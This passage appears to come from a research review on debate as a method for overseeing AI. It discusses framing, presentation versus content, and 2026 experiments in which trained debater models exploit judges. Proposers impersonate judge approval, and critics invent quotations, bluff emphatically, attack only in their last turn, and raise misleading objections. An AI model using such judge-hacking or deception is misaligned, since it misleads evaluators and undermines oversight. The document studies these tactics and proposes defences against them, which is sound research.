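The frames are information equivalent with respect to $H$ when the last fraction is 1 for both wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors say "90% survive" 80% of the time when the rate is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise say "10% die". A patient who starts out 50% confident that the rate is better than usual should move to 67% on hearing "90% survive" and to 25% on hearing "10% die". The second wording moves the patient further because it is less expected. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) gives a reason to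 expect this pattern in doctors' wording, since speakers tend to name whichever part is larger or has grown.

Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Students read that a basketball player's performance was "quite unusual" and that he had either made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. Those who read "made" rated his value to the team at 4.93 out of 10, and those who read "missed" rated it at 3.42. Other students read the same descriptions but only estimated a typical player's performance. Their estimates averaged 42% of shots made after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed".

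The researchers then gave each estimate to a new student, and all of these students read the same description, that the player had made 40% and missed 60%. They still rated the player at 5.50 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This difference is about two thirds the size of the original, and Leong and colleagues could not distinguish the two effects statistically. A second experiment found smaller framing effects among people who knew the sport well, who presumably had less need to guess what was typical.

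The last fraction in the formula changes in a debate. A debater assigned to argue for surgery will write "90% survive" whether or not the rate is better than usual, so the judge learns nothing from the wording beyond the number itself. Leong (2018) reports that speakers chose informative frames in a condition where they cooperated with their listeners, but opposing debaters have no reason to cooperate with the judge in this way. The same frame can therefore be content when a doctor uses it with a patient but presentation in a debate. The judge should ignore the frame and ask for the usual survival rate, which either debater can supply.

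Judges may keep drawing inferences from wording out of habit, and good readers may be especially prone to it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 American adults a report that girls and boys do equally well at mathematics. One version compared girls to boys ("girls do just as well as boys"), which implies that boys set the standard, and the other compared boys to girls. Among the 71% of readers who cited the comparison as influencing them, 51% judged boys naturally better after the first version and 29% after the second. Among the other readers, the figures were 77% and 35%. People who chose the group that the wording treated as the standard also scored higher on a test of spotting implied meanings, averaging 80% against 70%. Part of the effect thus came from understanding English well, and a judge trained to ignore such cues might become a worse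 reader.

A paraphraser that gives both halves of a frame, as in "90% survive and 10% die", may not neutralize it. The basketball ratings were higher overall when students read both halves, and Leong and colleagues cite earlier work in which double frames also produced relatively favourable evaluations. Word order can also frame a claim, since "girls and boys do equally well" still puts one group first. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describe framing as an unavoidable feature of communication. If they are right, a house style can give both debaters the same frame but can't remove framing.

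### Hedges, emphasis, order, examples and analogies

Hedges count as content under the test, because "usually" and "always" are true in different circumstances. But their meanings are imprecise. Windschitl (2003) notes that one reader may take "quite unlikely" to mean a probability of 0.05 and another 0.20. A number would be clearer, but only the debater knows which number to write, and paraphrasers often change the certainty of a claim even when they don't convert it to a number.

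An opponent can refute only some kinds of emphasis. In the honest ice cube argument, "exactly" makes a claim that a careful measurement could disprove. "No room for doubt" expresses the debater's confidence, which is evidence only if a less certain debater would have written something else. A dishonest debater would write the same phrase, so a judge can disregard it, as with a frame. Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues punished debaters they caught lying, so refutable emphasis has some value as evidence, because a debater who uses it risks losing.

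The order in which the two sides speak is independent of content. The order of points within an argument is harder to separate from it. Reordering the premises doesn't affect an argument's validity, but a reader who meets a term before its definition may not follow the argument. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the value of a fact even depended on which fact it answered.

An example is partly evidence and partly illustration. If a debater supports a treatment by describing one patient who recovered, replacing that patient with an equally typical one who also recovered would change how vivid the argument is but not how well supported it is. But if the debater picked the only patient who recovered, rewording cannot fix the argument, because the problem is the choice of patient.

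An analogy can be part of an argument's reasoning. The dishonest ice cube argument can be made without the life jacket analogy, but the analogy gives the judge a way to test it. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treat an analogy as a claim that one relation resembles another, here that trapped air is to the ice as a life jacket is to a swimmer. A swimmer who takes off a nearly weightless jacket and keeps floating rides lower in the water but still displaces only their own weight of water. The water level therefore stays the same, and the dishonest debater's own analogy refutes the argument. A paraphraser that deletes both sides' analogies may thus deprive honest debaters of a rebuttal.

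### Attempts to measure the two separately

Philosophers can leave the boundary vague, but someone who wants to subtract presentation from a score needs a number for it. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to estimate what content and style each contribute to winning. They used 118 Oxford-style debates, in which panels of experts argue for or against a motion and the side that gains more audience votes wins. Their program split each debate into about 14 topics and treated each topic as strong or weak for each side. In simplified form, a side's score was

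$$\sum_j\sum_f\,(w_f+w_{f,h_j})\,x_{jf},$$

where $x_{jf}$ is how often argument $j$ shows a linguistic feature $f$, such as "you", a question or a formal word, and $h_j$ is the strength of that argument's topic. The model learned the weights $w$ from the other debates. It allowed the same word to help a side on a strong topic and hurt it on a weak one.

Linguistic features alone predicted the winner in 66.1% of debates (78). Adding topic strength raised this to 73.7% (87). The size of the gain depended on how Wang and colleagues initialized the strengths. With random starting values, accuracy was 67.8%, only two debates more than with the features alone, though they found no significant difference between the starting points.

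The larger problem is that the model inferred the "strength" of a new debate's content from its style. Nobody had told it which topics were strong, so it had chosen the labels that best fitted the wording. Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the ratings of three people who didn't know who had won. On average, the raters found 44.4% of topics strong for the winners and 30.1% strong for the losers. But they read the arguments in the speakers' own words, so style could have swayed them too, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Strength also meant persuasiveness to an audience, and the motions had no known correct answers, so the labels couldn't be used to check whether the stronger side was right.

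The formula shows an assumption behind simpler corrections such as neutral rewriting and style control, which work best if a judge's score is the credit for content plus the credit for presentation. If a feature's effect depends on the argument it appears in, subtracting the same amount every time will not correct for it. The neuroscience experiments by Väth and colleagues give mixed evidence on this. In the classroom, the irrelevant remark mainly hurt the good explanation, but the online study found no significant difference of this kind.

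Studies of model judges separate content from presentation best when the presentational feature is mechanical, as in Soumik's markdown pairs. Rewriting answers in one shared style left much of the self-preference that Chen and colleagues had measured. The remaining preference could be for the content or for traces of style that survived the rewriting, and comparing results before and after rewriting cannot show which.

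### Which parts separate

Layout, verbatim repetition, insults that imply nothing about the question, and the order of the two sides can be cleanly separated from content. A developer can change any of them and check that the claims are the same without understanding the argument.

Hedges, framing, emphasis, register and the order of points within an argument can be separated from content to varying degrees. Removing them usually loses little content, but how much depends on what the debater meant and what the judge already knows. Reference points are the easiest of these to separate, because a debater can state them outright, for example by giving the usual survival rate, so the judge has less to infer from the wording.

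The choice of which facts to mention, the words that weigh one fact against another, and analogies that an inference depends on cannot be separated into content and presentation. A paraphraser cannot remove them without changing the argument, but leaving them in preserves much of what made it persuasive.

The line between content and presentation also depends on the judge. "Archimedes' principle" is a premise to a judge who knows the principle and can apply it to the ice cube, but only a famous name to any other judge.

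## Exploitation that survives in trained debaters

Most debate experiments use models that have not been trained to win. Training on verdicts rewards whatever persuades the judge, whether content or presentation. In 2026 several groups optimized debaters this way and read the transcripts, which show what debaters learn and which tactics a filter could stop.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

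Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In debate, a critic with a word limit replied to the solution before the judge decided. In a third set-up, an answer key replaced the judge, which shows roughly how far training could go with perfect supervision.

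| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the last column more important than the two-point gain. Only an answer key shows when accuracy has peaked, so developers without one would probably train past the peak.

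To track exploitation, the researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth as training went on. Plain accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 75 times in 100, yet it approves wrong solutions almost as readily as right ones. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals

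$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{s(1-s)}},$$

where $a$ is the share of right solutions that the judge approves, $b$ is the share of wrong ones that it approves, $q$ is the share of all solutions that are right, and $s$ is the share of all solutions that the judge approves. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the example it is 0.19. It declined steadily in the baseline and held up for much longer under debate.

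### What proposers learned without an opponent

The baseline proposer learned to impersonate the judge, writing comments into its own solutions as if the judge or a critic had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

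One published example concerns a boss who puts nine letters, one at a time and in order, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128, the number of subsets of letters 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon. If $k$ earlier letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be absent from it, so the right answer is

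$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

The solution doesn't address this. It includes remarks from an imaginary critic who can't find a flaw and an imaginary judge who calls the logic clean, along with a prediction of an "easy win." The real judge restated the argument with letter 9 last, where the solution had put it first, and approved the answer.

Adding an opponent mostly stopped this behaviour. Late in debate training, the proposer no longer used the baseline's hacks, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

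### What critics learned

The critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and raises only errors that change the result, but its reward rose only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Another prompt asking for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

Some of what the critic learned was useful, such as pointing out steps that the solution had skipped. In one case the proposer found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that at this bound the underlying cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem needs three positive ones. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the solution.

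The critic also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. At the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language. In a separate account of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critics that wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw."

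Bluffing became the main tactic when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. When the researchers gave the proposer a rebuttal, it responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. But the rebuttal kept the weak judge's verdicts closer to the truth, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and a single critique.

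The extra turn brought no advantage with the standard judge. A rebuttal helps most when the judge can't check the critique, which may help explain why rebuttals made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

Persuading a judge of the truth was also hard to learn. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the solutions fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy to provide a useful training signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. The result casts some doubt on the 2018 hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, since the critic could learn to recognize errors but struggled to convince the judge of them.

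### Word caps and other attempted fixes

In the preliminary runs without a word limit, long-winded critics soon won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Training was stable when the researchers penalized each word over a limit, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic could still occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy didn't suffer.

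Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. They do not treat the caps as a solution, because the judge may miss a subtle error that the critic has no room to explain. The critic also has an advantage, because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer must write one that survives any attack.

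They tried several other fixes:

- They made the proposer write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check small pieces in turn. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format took effort away from the mathematics.
- They showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Models exploited this judge faster than the baseline's.
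- In preliminary debates they allowed draws, or used a critic that did not train. Results were similar to the baseline or worse.

The numbered steps resemble the restricted formats that developers might impose on debaters. The test shows that dividing an argument into short pieces does not protect a judge working alone. Because the test had no opponent, it provides little evidence on how short claims affect a judge when an opponent can challenge each one.

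### Critics that agree first and attack last

Critics did more harm in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics before a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic replied, the proposer answered, and the critic spoke last.

After about 50 training steps, the judge in this version became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. It would say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same pattern appeared, more slowly and less severely, when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

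The proposer's solutions kept improving anyway. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $a$ again be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and $b$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A proposer that is right a fraction $q$ of the time expects a reward of

$$qa+(1-q)b=b+q(a-b).$$

This rises with $q$ whenever $a$ is greater than $b$. Suppose the critic's attacks lower $a$ from 0.9 to 0.3 and $b$ from 0.5 to 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the proposer still gains from being correct, though only half as much as before. If the critic wins nearly every debate, $a$ and $b$ are both close to zero and the proposer gets almost no signal, which may partly explain why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's uncapped runs.

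A test by Kenton and colleagues fits this explanation. They told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, and throughout training it invented arithmetic errors, which the judge accepted as real. The proposer still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

How much the critic's dishonesty matters therefore depends on how developers use the debate. In DeepMind's scheme, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues say that a lying critic can still be part of a debate that works correctly, and compare it to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning does not apply when a developer uses the verdict as the answer, because each exploited verdict is then a wrong answer.

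The evidence from Wells and colleagues is preliminary. They used a single random seed and had tuned the debate prompts more than the baseline's. With the stronger judge, the training methods gave nearly indistinguishable results. The researchers attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, which always rewarded it for rejection and gave it the last word. They suggest penalizing critics whose objections the proposer can show to be spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would work or whether subtler exploits would emerge.

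### Selecting winning arguments instead of training

Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated it by selection. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weak judge scored every combination. The researchers then calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it drew $n$ of them at random and kept the one most likely to win. If a solution ranks $r$th from the bottom among $N$, its chance of selection is

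$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one is selected 18% of the time at $n=10$ and 33% at $n=20$. The researchers could therefore increase the optimization pressure on the proposer and the critic separately, without generating anything new.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, on 28 questions about programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. On programming, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles, this improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the loss of accuracy on programming and also helped on proofs. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs.

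A critic that simply followed its instructions did about as well as one optimized by selecting its most damaging critiques. If that holds under real training, developers could get most of the benefit of debate from a critic that never learns to exploit the judge. This result conflicts with preliminary runs at DeepMind, in which an untrained critic failed to beat the baseline. One possible reason is that selection can only choose among arguments a model already writes, whereas training may teach a proposer to defeat an opponent that never adapts.

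Arcadia Alignment lists further reasons for caution. Its statistical test could not detect small benefits from a better critic. Selection within one question can't produce tricks that work on every question, but training might favour such tricks. DeepMind's results suggest that they exist, since learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. Arcadia's debaters also could not reason privately, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them.

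### Selective evidence and control of the question

Capitals and insults are easy to spot, but a debater can also win with only true statements. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, considers a judge who treats each piece of evidence as if nobody had selected it. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if all $K$ features are present, as when a machine is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound. The honest debater has to reveal all ten, while the opponent can spend its turns on irrelevant facts. If the format allows six facts per side, the honest debater can't finish its case, so a tighter cap makes this tactic stronger.

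The study also describes stalling, in which a dishonest debater makes a plausible but misleading point that takes so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience and falls back on a first impression. In one of its models, a debater raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, and the opponent has to use a turn to supply the fix. It also notes that if every new argument surprises the judge, the last speaker always wins. The critics in the work by Wells and colleagues exploited a similar weakness.

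Debaters can also change what the dispute is about. DeepMind's critic asked whether the numbers were real or complex, and its proposer called problems flawed. The chatbots Liu, Yu and colleagues trained added requirements the user had never made. In the human debates OpenAI ran in 2019, dishonest debaters won by breaking the problem down misleadingly.

One critic at DeepMind cast doubt on a correct solution to a problem about the equation $x^y=y^x$ without saying anything false. It asked the judge to examine the derivative of $\ln t/t$ carefully and said that this step was crucial, but alleged no error. One version of its instructions had recommended this tactic for cases where it found no mistake. Neither a paraphraser nor a fact-checker would have anything to fix. In this case the proposer pointed out in its rebuttal that the calculation was standard, and the weakened judge approved the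 solution.

### Arguments too large to check

Beth Barnes could not find the false step in her argument about the two water pipes, which is an obfuscated argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the general form, in which a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims of which only one is false, and neither side knows which. The opponent can only guess, so with 50 sub-claims, a single challenge hits the false one 2% of the time.

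Under the usual rules, a debater who can't point to a flaw loses the point, so an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater force a draw, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Reversing the rule would not help, because any long honest argument would then lose too. Word limits don't help either, as the pipe argument showed.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. The prover then picks one sub-claim to pursue, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken.

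The estimator can doubt a conclusion without finding the error, because it assigns a probability to each step. If it gives each of 50 steps a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the whole chain has a probability of $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. But the guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. This chain fails that condition, because at 99.9% per step its probability would be 95%, and few estimators can tell 98% from 99.9%.

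*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the condition part of the rules. Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 relevant papers are sound and support it. A debater claims that 66 papers meet that standard. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. An opponent who checks one claim at random has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one.

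If the debater instead claims that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, and a random check catches it only 2% of the time. Under the new rules, a debater loses if the opponent shows that their argument is this sensitive to a single error.

The number $\rho$ measures sensitivity and is roughly 4 when two thirds of the evidence is supposed to agree. If an argument has $d$ levels of sub-claims, the opponent catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ per debate. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking every sub-claim instead, with 99 branches at each of the three levels, would take about 970,000 checks. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgment is through verdicts.

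The rule can also hurt honest debaters. If every step of an argument has to hold, $\rho$ equals the number of steps, so a long mathematical proof or physical derivation is as sensitive as an argument can be. Barnes's pipe argument would probably lose under the rule, and so would a correct derivation of the same length. The rule suits conclusions that rest on many partly redundant pieces of evidence.

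*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the only training experiment on the estimator idea, trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, on questions about long stories. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with one another. The experiment did not measure obfuscation, so its failure is better evidence of how hard it is to teach small models to play the game than of whether the game works.

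### Human judges

None of these training and selection experiments used human judges, so the evidence about people is indirect. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to produce convincing but factually flawed answers. This is the same problem the baseline had, but with human judges, and the study had no opposing debater.

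In Carro and colleagues' debates, readers who started out less confident gained more accuracy, which fits the idea that debate informs people more easily than it changes their minds. But the debaters had not trained against human readers, and people might gain less from debaters that had learned their weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues came closer to optimizing for persuasion, because they kept only the rewritten speeches that had already swayed a model judge.

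Neither experiment varied the number of factual claims separately from their accuracy, so they leave open whether many specific but false claims would persuade people more than a few true ones. Such claims would be hard to filter, because a neutral rewrite would preserve names and numbers as content. A reader also needs time to check each claim, so a large number of false ones could work on people much as the obfuscated argument works on an opponent.

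### Tactics and what would remove them

The table pairs each tactic with the remedy most likely to remove it. These pairings are inferences from how the tactics work, because researchers have tested only word caps and extra turns on trained debaters.

| Tactic | Who used it | Likely remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type, capitals, emotive condemnation | Trained critics | Neutral rewriting | The claim that the solution is wrong |
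| Impersonating the judge or critic | Proposers without an opponent | Neutral rewriting, or an opponent | The flawed solution |
| Overwhelming length | Critics without a word limit | Length cap | Short bluffs |
| Invented quotations | Critics facing a weakened judge | Quote checking | Genuine quotations that prove nothing |
| Agreeing first, attacking last | Critics with the last word | Simultaneous final statements | Unfounded attacks made earlier |
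| Condemning every solution | Trained critics | A penalty for spurious objections | Objections that are hard to disprove |
| Casting doubt without alleging an error | A critic following its instructions | A rule that critics must name an error | Weak or invented errors |
| Quibbles about the wording of the question | Trained critics | None fully; clearer questions help | Ambiguities nobody foresaw |
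| Confident shortcuts | Proposers, even with a critic | None of these; an able opponent helps | Gaps the critic misses |
| Selecting true but misleading evidence | Dishonest debaters in earlier experiments | None of these; an able opponent helps | Facts the opponent misses |
| Arguments too large to check | Human debaters | Sensitivity rules, for some questions | Long chains in which every step matters |

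Quote checking is the easiest addition. Debates about mathematics have no hidden story to quote from, but a program could match a critic's quotations against the proposer's solution and the text of the problem. It could not check whether the proposer had misread the problem, so it would not stop the other half of the critics' bluffing.

A penalty for spurious objections would need more care. Someone has to decide which objections are spurious, and if the judge decides, the critic can exploit that decision too. Combined with a 100-word cap, the penalty could also lead a critic to withhold real flaws that it can't explain within the cap, which are the ones developers most want to hear about.

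Neutral rewriting would remove the tactics that a human auditor can notice most easily, such as capitals. A rewritten bluff would read "The solution contains an error in its third step," and the judge would still have to check the step. The rewrite would help if the judge was reacting to the capitals, but not if the judge tends to believe any specific accusation. It would also remove a sign to the auditor that the critic was bluffing.

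If rewriting and caps block the tactics at the top of the table, debaters may put more effort into those at the bottom, against which the opponent is the main protection. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training process counteracts this.

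## What honest debaters lose under restriction

The word limits that kept DeepMind's critics from overwhelming the judge also cut short explanations that might have helped it. Such a loss lowers accuracy only if the honest side loses more than the dishonest side. Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict are $L$ when neither debater may use some device, such as an analogy. If the device is worth $h$ to an honest debater and $d$ to a dishonest one, allowing it to both gives

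$$L+h-d.$$

At $L=0.4$, the judge is right 60% of the time without the device. With $h=0.5$ and $d=0.3$, allowing the device raises this to 65%, so a ban would lower accuracy by five points. With $h=0.3$ and $d=0.5$, allowing it lowers accuracy to 55%, so a ban would help.

Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best with quotations and no prose, which suggests that $d$ was larger than $h$ for prose as a whole. But prose includes explanation, analogy and narrative, and the difference between $d$ and $h$ may vary among them.

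### Explanation

An explanation connects evidence to a conclusion. A judge who has never studied buoyancy may accept that ice weighs the same after it melts and still not see why that determines whether the water level changes.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to check claims that other people had written to fool readers. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the passages. The table shows how often people were right.

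| | Claim alone | With passages | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly | 49% | 54% | 35% |

Explanations also took less time to read, about one minute per claim compared with two and a half for the passages. A correct explanation raised the log-odds of a correct judgment by about 1.45, and a wrong one lowered them by about 0.58, so $h$ was well above $d$. However, ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. If it had been wrong half the time, like the consultants in debate experiments, the same figures would give 61% accuracy with explanations and about 66% with passages.

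The explanations were also meant to be correct. Si and colleagues came closer to a debate when they had ChatGPT write one explanation for each side of every claim. Readers then relied less on wrong explanations, but they were no more accurate than readers of the passages. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. The explanation against it cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had been there, and Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting the claim. Both facts would pass a quote check, because the errors are in the reasoning.

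In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and then revised their ratings. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports a difference of 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Those figures suggest that $d$ is larger than $h$, although people who start out close to the truth have further to move when misled.

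The honest and deceptive explanations in that experiment did not differ detectably in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so a neutral rewrite would probably leave most of the deceptive advantage in place. Logic mattered more than these features. People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not support the verdict, and an opponent can point out that flaw.

Explanations might keep much of their value if they had to be tied to evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims each, with the underlying documents one click away. Some also got an explanation that named the passages behind the verdict or behind the AI's uncertainty. People rated the documents as the most useful information whether or not they had an explanation. Those with explanations opened the documents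 less, but went back to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses these results and reports that such explanations did not make people follow wrong advice more often than no explanation did. It contrasts these explanations with the summaries in earlier studies, which had persuaded people of wrong conclusions. A debate rule could similarly require every explanatory sentence to name the quotation it relies on. This would protect a debate judge less, because the judge usually can't open the source and has to rely on the opponent to supply missing context. Warren and colleagues' participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of accepting a verdict, whereas a debate judge has to pick a side.

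### Analogy

An analogy lets a judge use something familiar to make predictions about something unfamiliar. Here is the honest answer to the ice cube question as bare claims, in 31 words:

> The level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. Melting does not change the weight of the ice. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

With an analogy, it takes 50:

> The level stays the same. Think of the glass as a kitchen scale, with the water level as the needle showing the total weight in the glass. An ice cube weighs the same after it melts, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing.

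The bare claims give readers every premise, but readers still have to work out that equal weight means the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The claims also offer no image to counter that of a cube held high by a life jacket of air. The analogy shows why melting makes no difference, but not why the water level should behave like a needle. Neither version explains that the dishonest debater is using "displaces" in two senses.

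The analogy can also lead to a new mistake. If the ice contains an iron spike, the total weight in the glass stays the same when the spike falls out and sinks, so the analogy implies that the water level won't change. But the level drops. A dishonest debater could truthfully point this out to discredit the whole analogy. The honest debater could prevent this by adding "as long as nothing sinks to the bottom", but that takes eight words, and a tight word limit encourages debaters to leave such qualifications out.

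Models can write bad analogies by accident. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025), GPT-4o wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts from high-school physics and biology, and researchers found only 16 of the 30 correct. Some of the faulty ones fit the concept so poorly that they could create misconceptions. When GPT-4o chose its best analogy for each concept, the researchers rated all five biology choices correct and satisfying. Current models probably do better, but an honest debater's analogy may still mislead the judge, and a dishonest debater only needs one that sounds right.

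An opponent can extend a bad analogy until it fails, as an honest debater could with the life jacket. This also uses words, and none of the debate experiments has tested analogies separately from the rest of the argument, so nobody knows whether analogies help honest or dishonest debaters more.

### Narrative

To answer a question about what happened, a judge must put scattered facts in order. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model to describe how jurors do this. Their *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior* describes three stages. Jurors build a story from the testimony and their own general knowledge, learn the possible verdicts from the trial judge's instructions, and then choose the verdict that best fits the story. They trust a story more if it covers the evidence, has no gaps or contradictions, resembles other events they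 know about, and has no plausible alternative.

Stories help because evidence in a trial arrives witness by witness, often out of order. They also give a large advantage to whichever side tells one. OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011) describes two experiments that Pennington and Hastie published in 1988. They took 119 statements from a real murder trial, in which the defence argued self-defence, and varied their order. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of participants voted guilty, compared with 31% when only the defence's was.

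The other experiment ended with a surprise memory test. Participants who had voted guilty remembered more of the statements that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember statements that the story implied but that were not in the evidence. The verdict may have affected what they remembered, rather than the reverse. Still, the result suggests that a dishonest debater can leave a false step unstated and let the judge supply it, and a quote check can't catch a claim that was never stated.

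A ban on narrative would not stop judges from making up their own stories. Jurors in Hastie and Pennington's research misunderstood a rule that a person claiming self-defence must first "exhaust all means to avoid combat". They imagined what the defendant could have done, decided that he should never have been at the scene, and wrongly concluded that he had lost the right to claim self-defence. A debater limited to bare claims would have trouble correcting such a story. Hastie and Pennington advise trial judges that a narrative interpretation is likely to help most when a jury asks for clarification.

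The true story can also be the less familiar one. Jurors, for example, convict less often in kidnapping cases that lack the stereotypical stolen child and ransom note. In the ice cube debate, the dishonest side can describe a sequence of events, while the honest side has to argue that the water level doesn't change.

Asking for verdicts in stages might weaken a story's influence without banning stories. In later experiments by Hastie and Pennington, the story model described people who gave one judgment at the end of the case, while people who gave a judgment after each block of evidence seemed to add up the items more mechanically. The two psychologists also found that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference, and they recommend that judges instruct jurors about both. Four trial judges they observed spent more time on these points than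 jurors did, but that was only a pilot study. The research mostly concerned criminal trials and left out cases likely to provoke strong emotion or prejudice. It does not show how language models handle evidence in story order.

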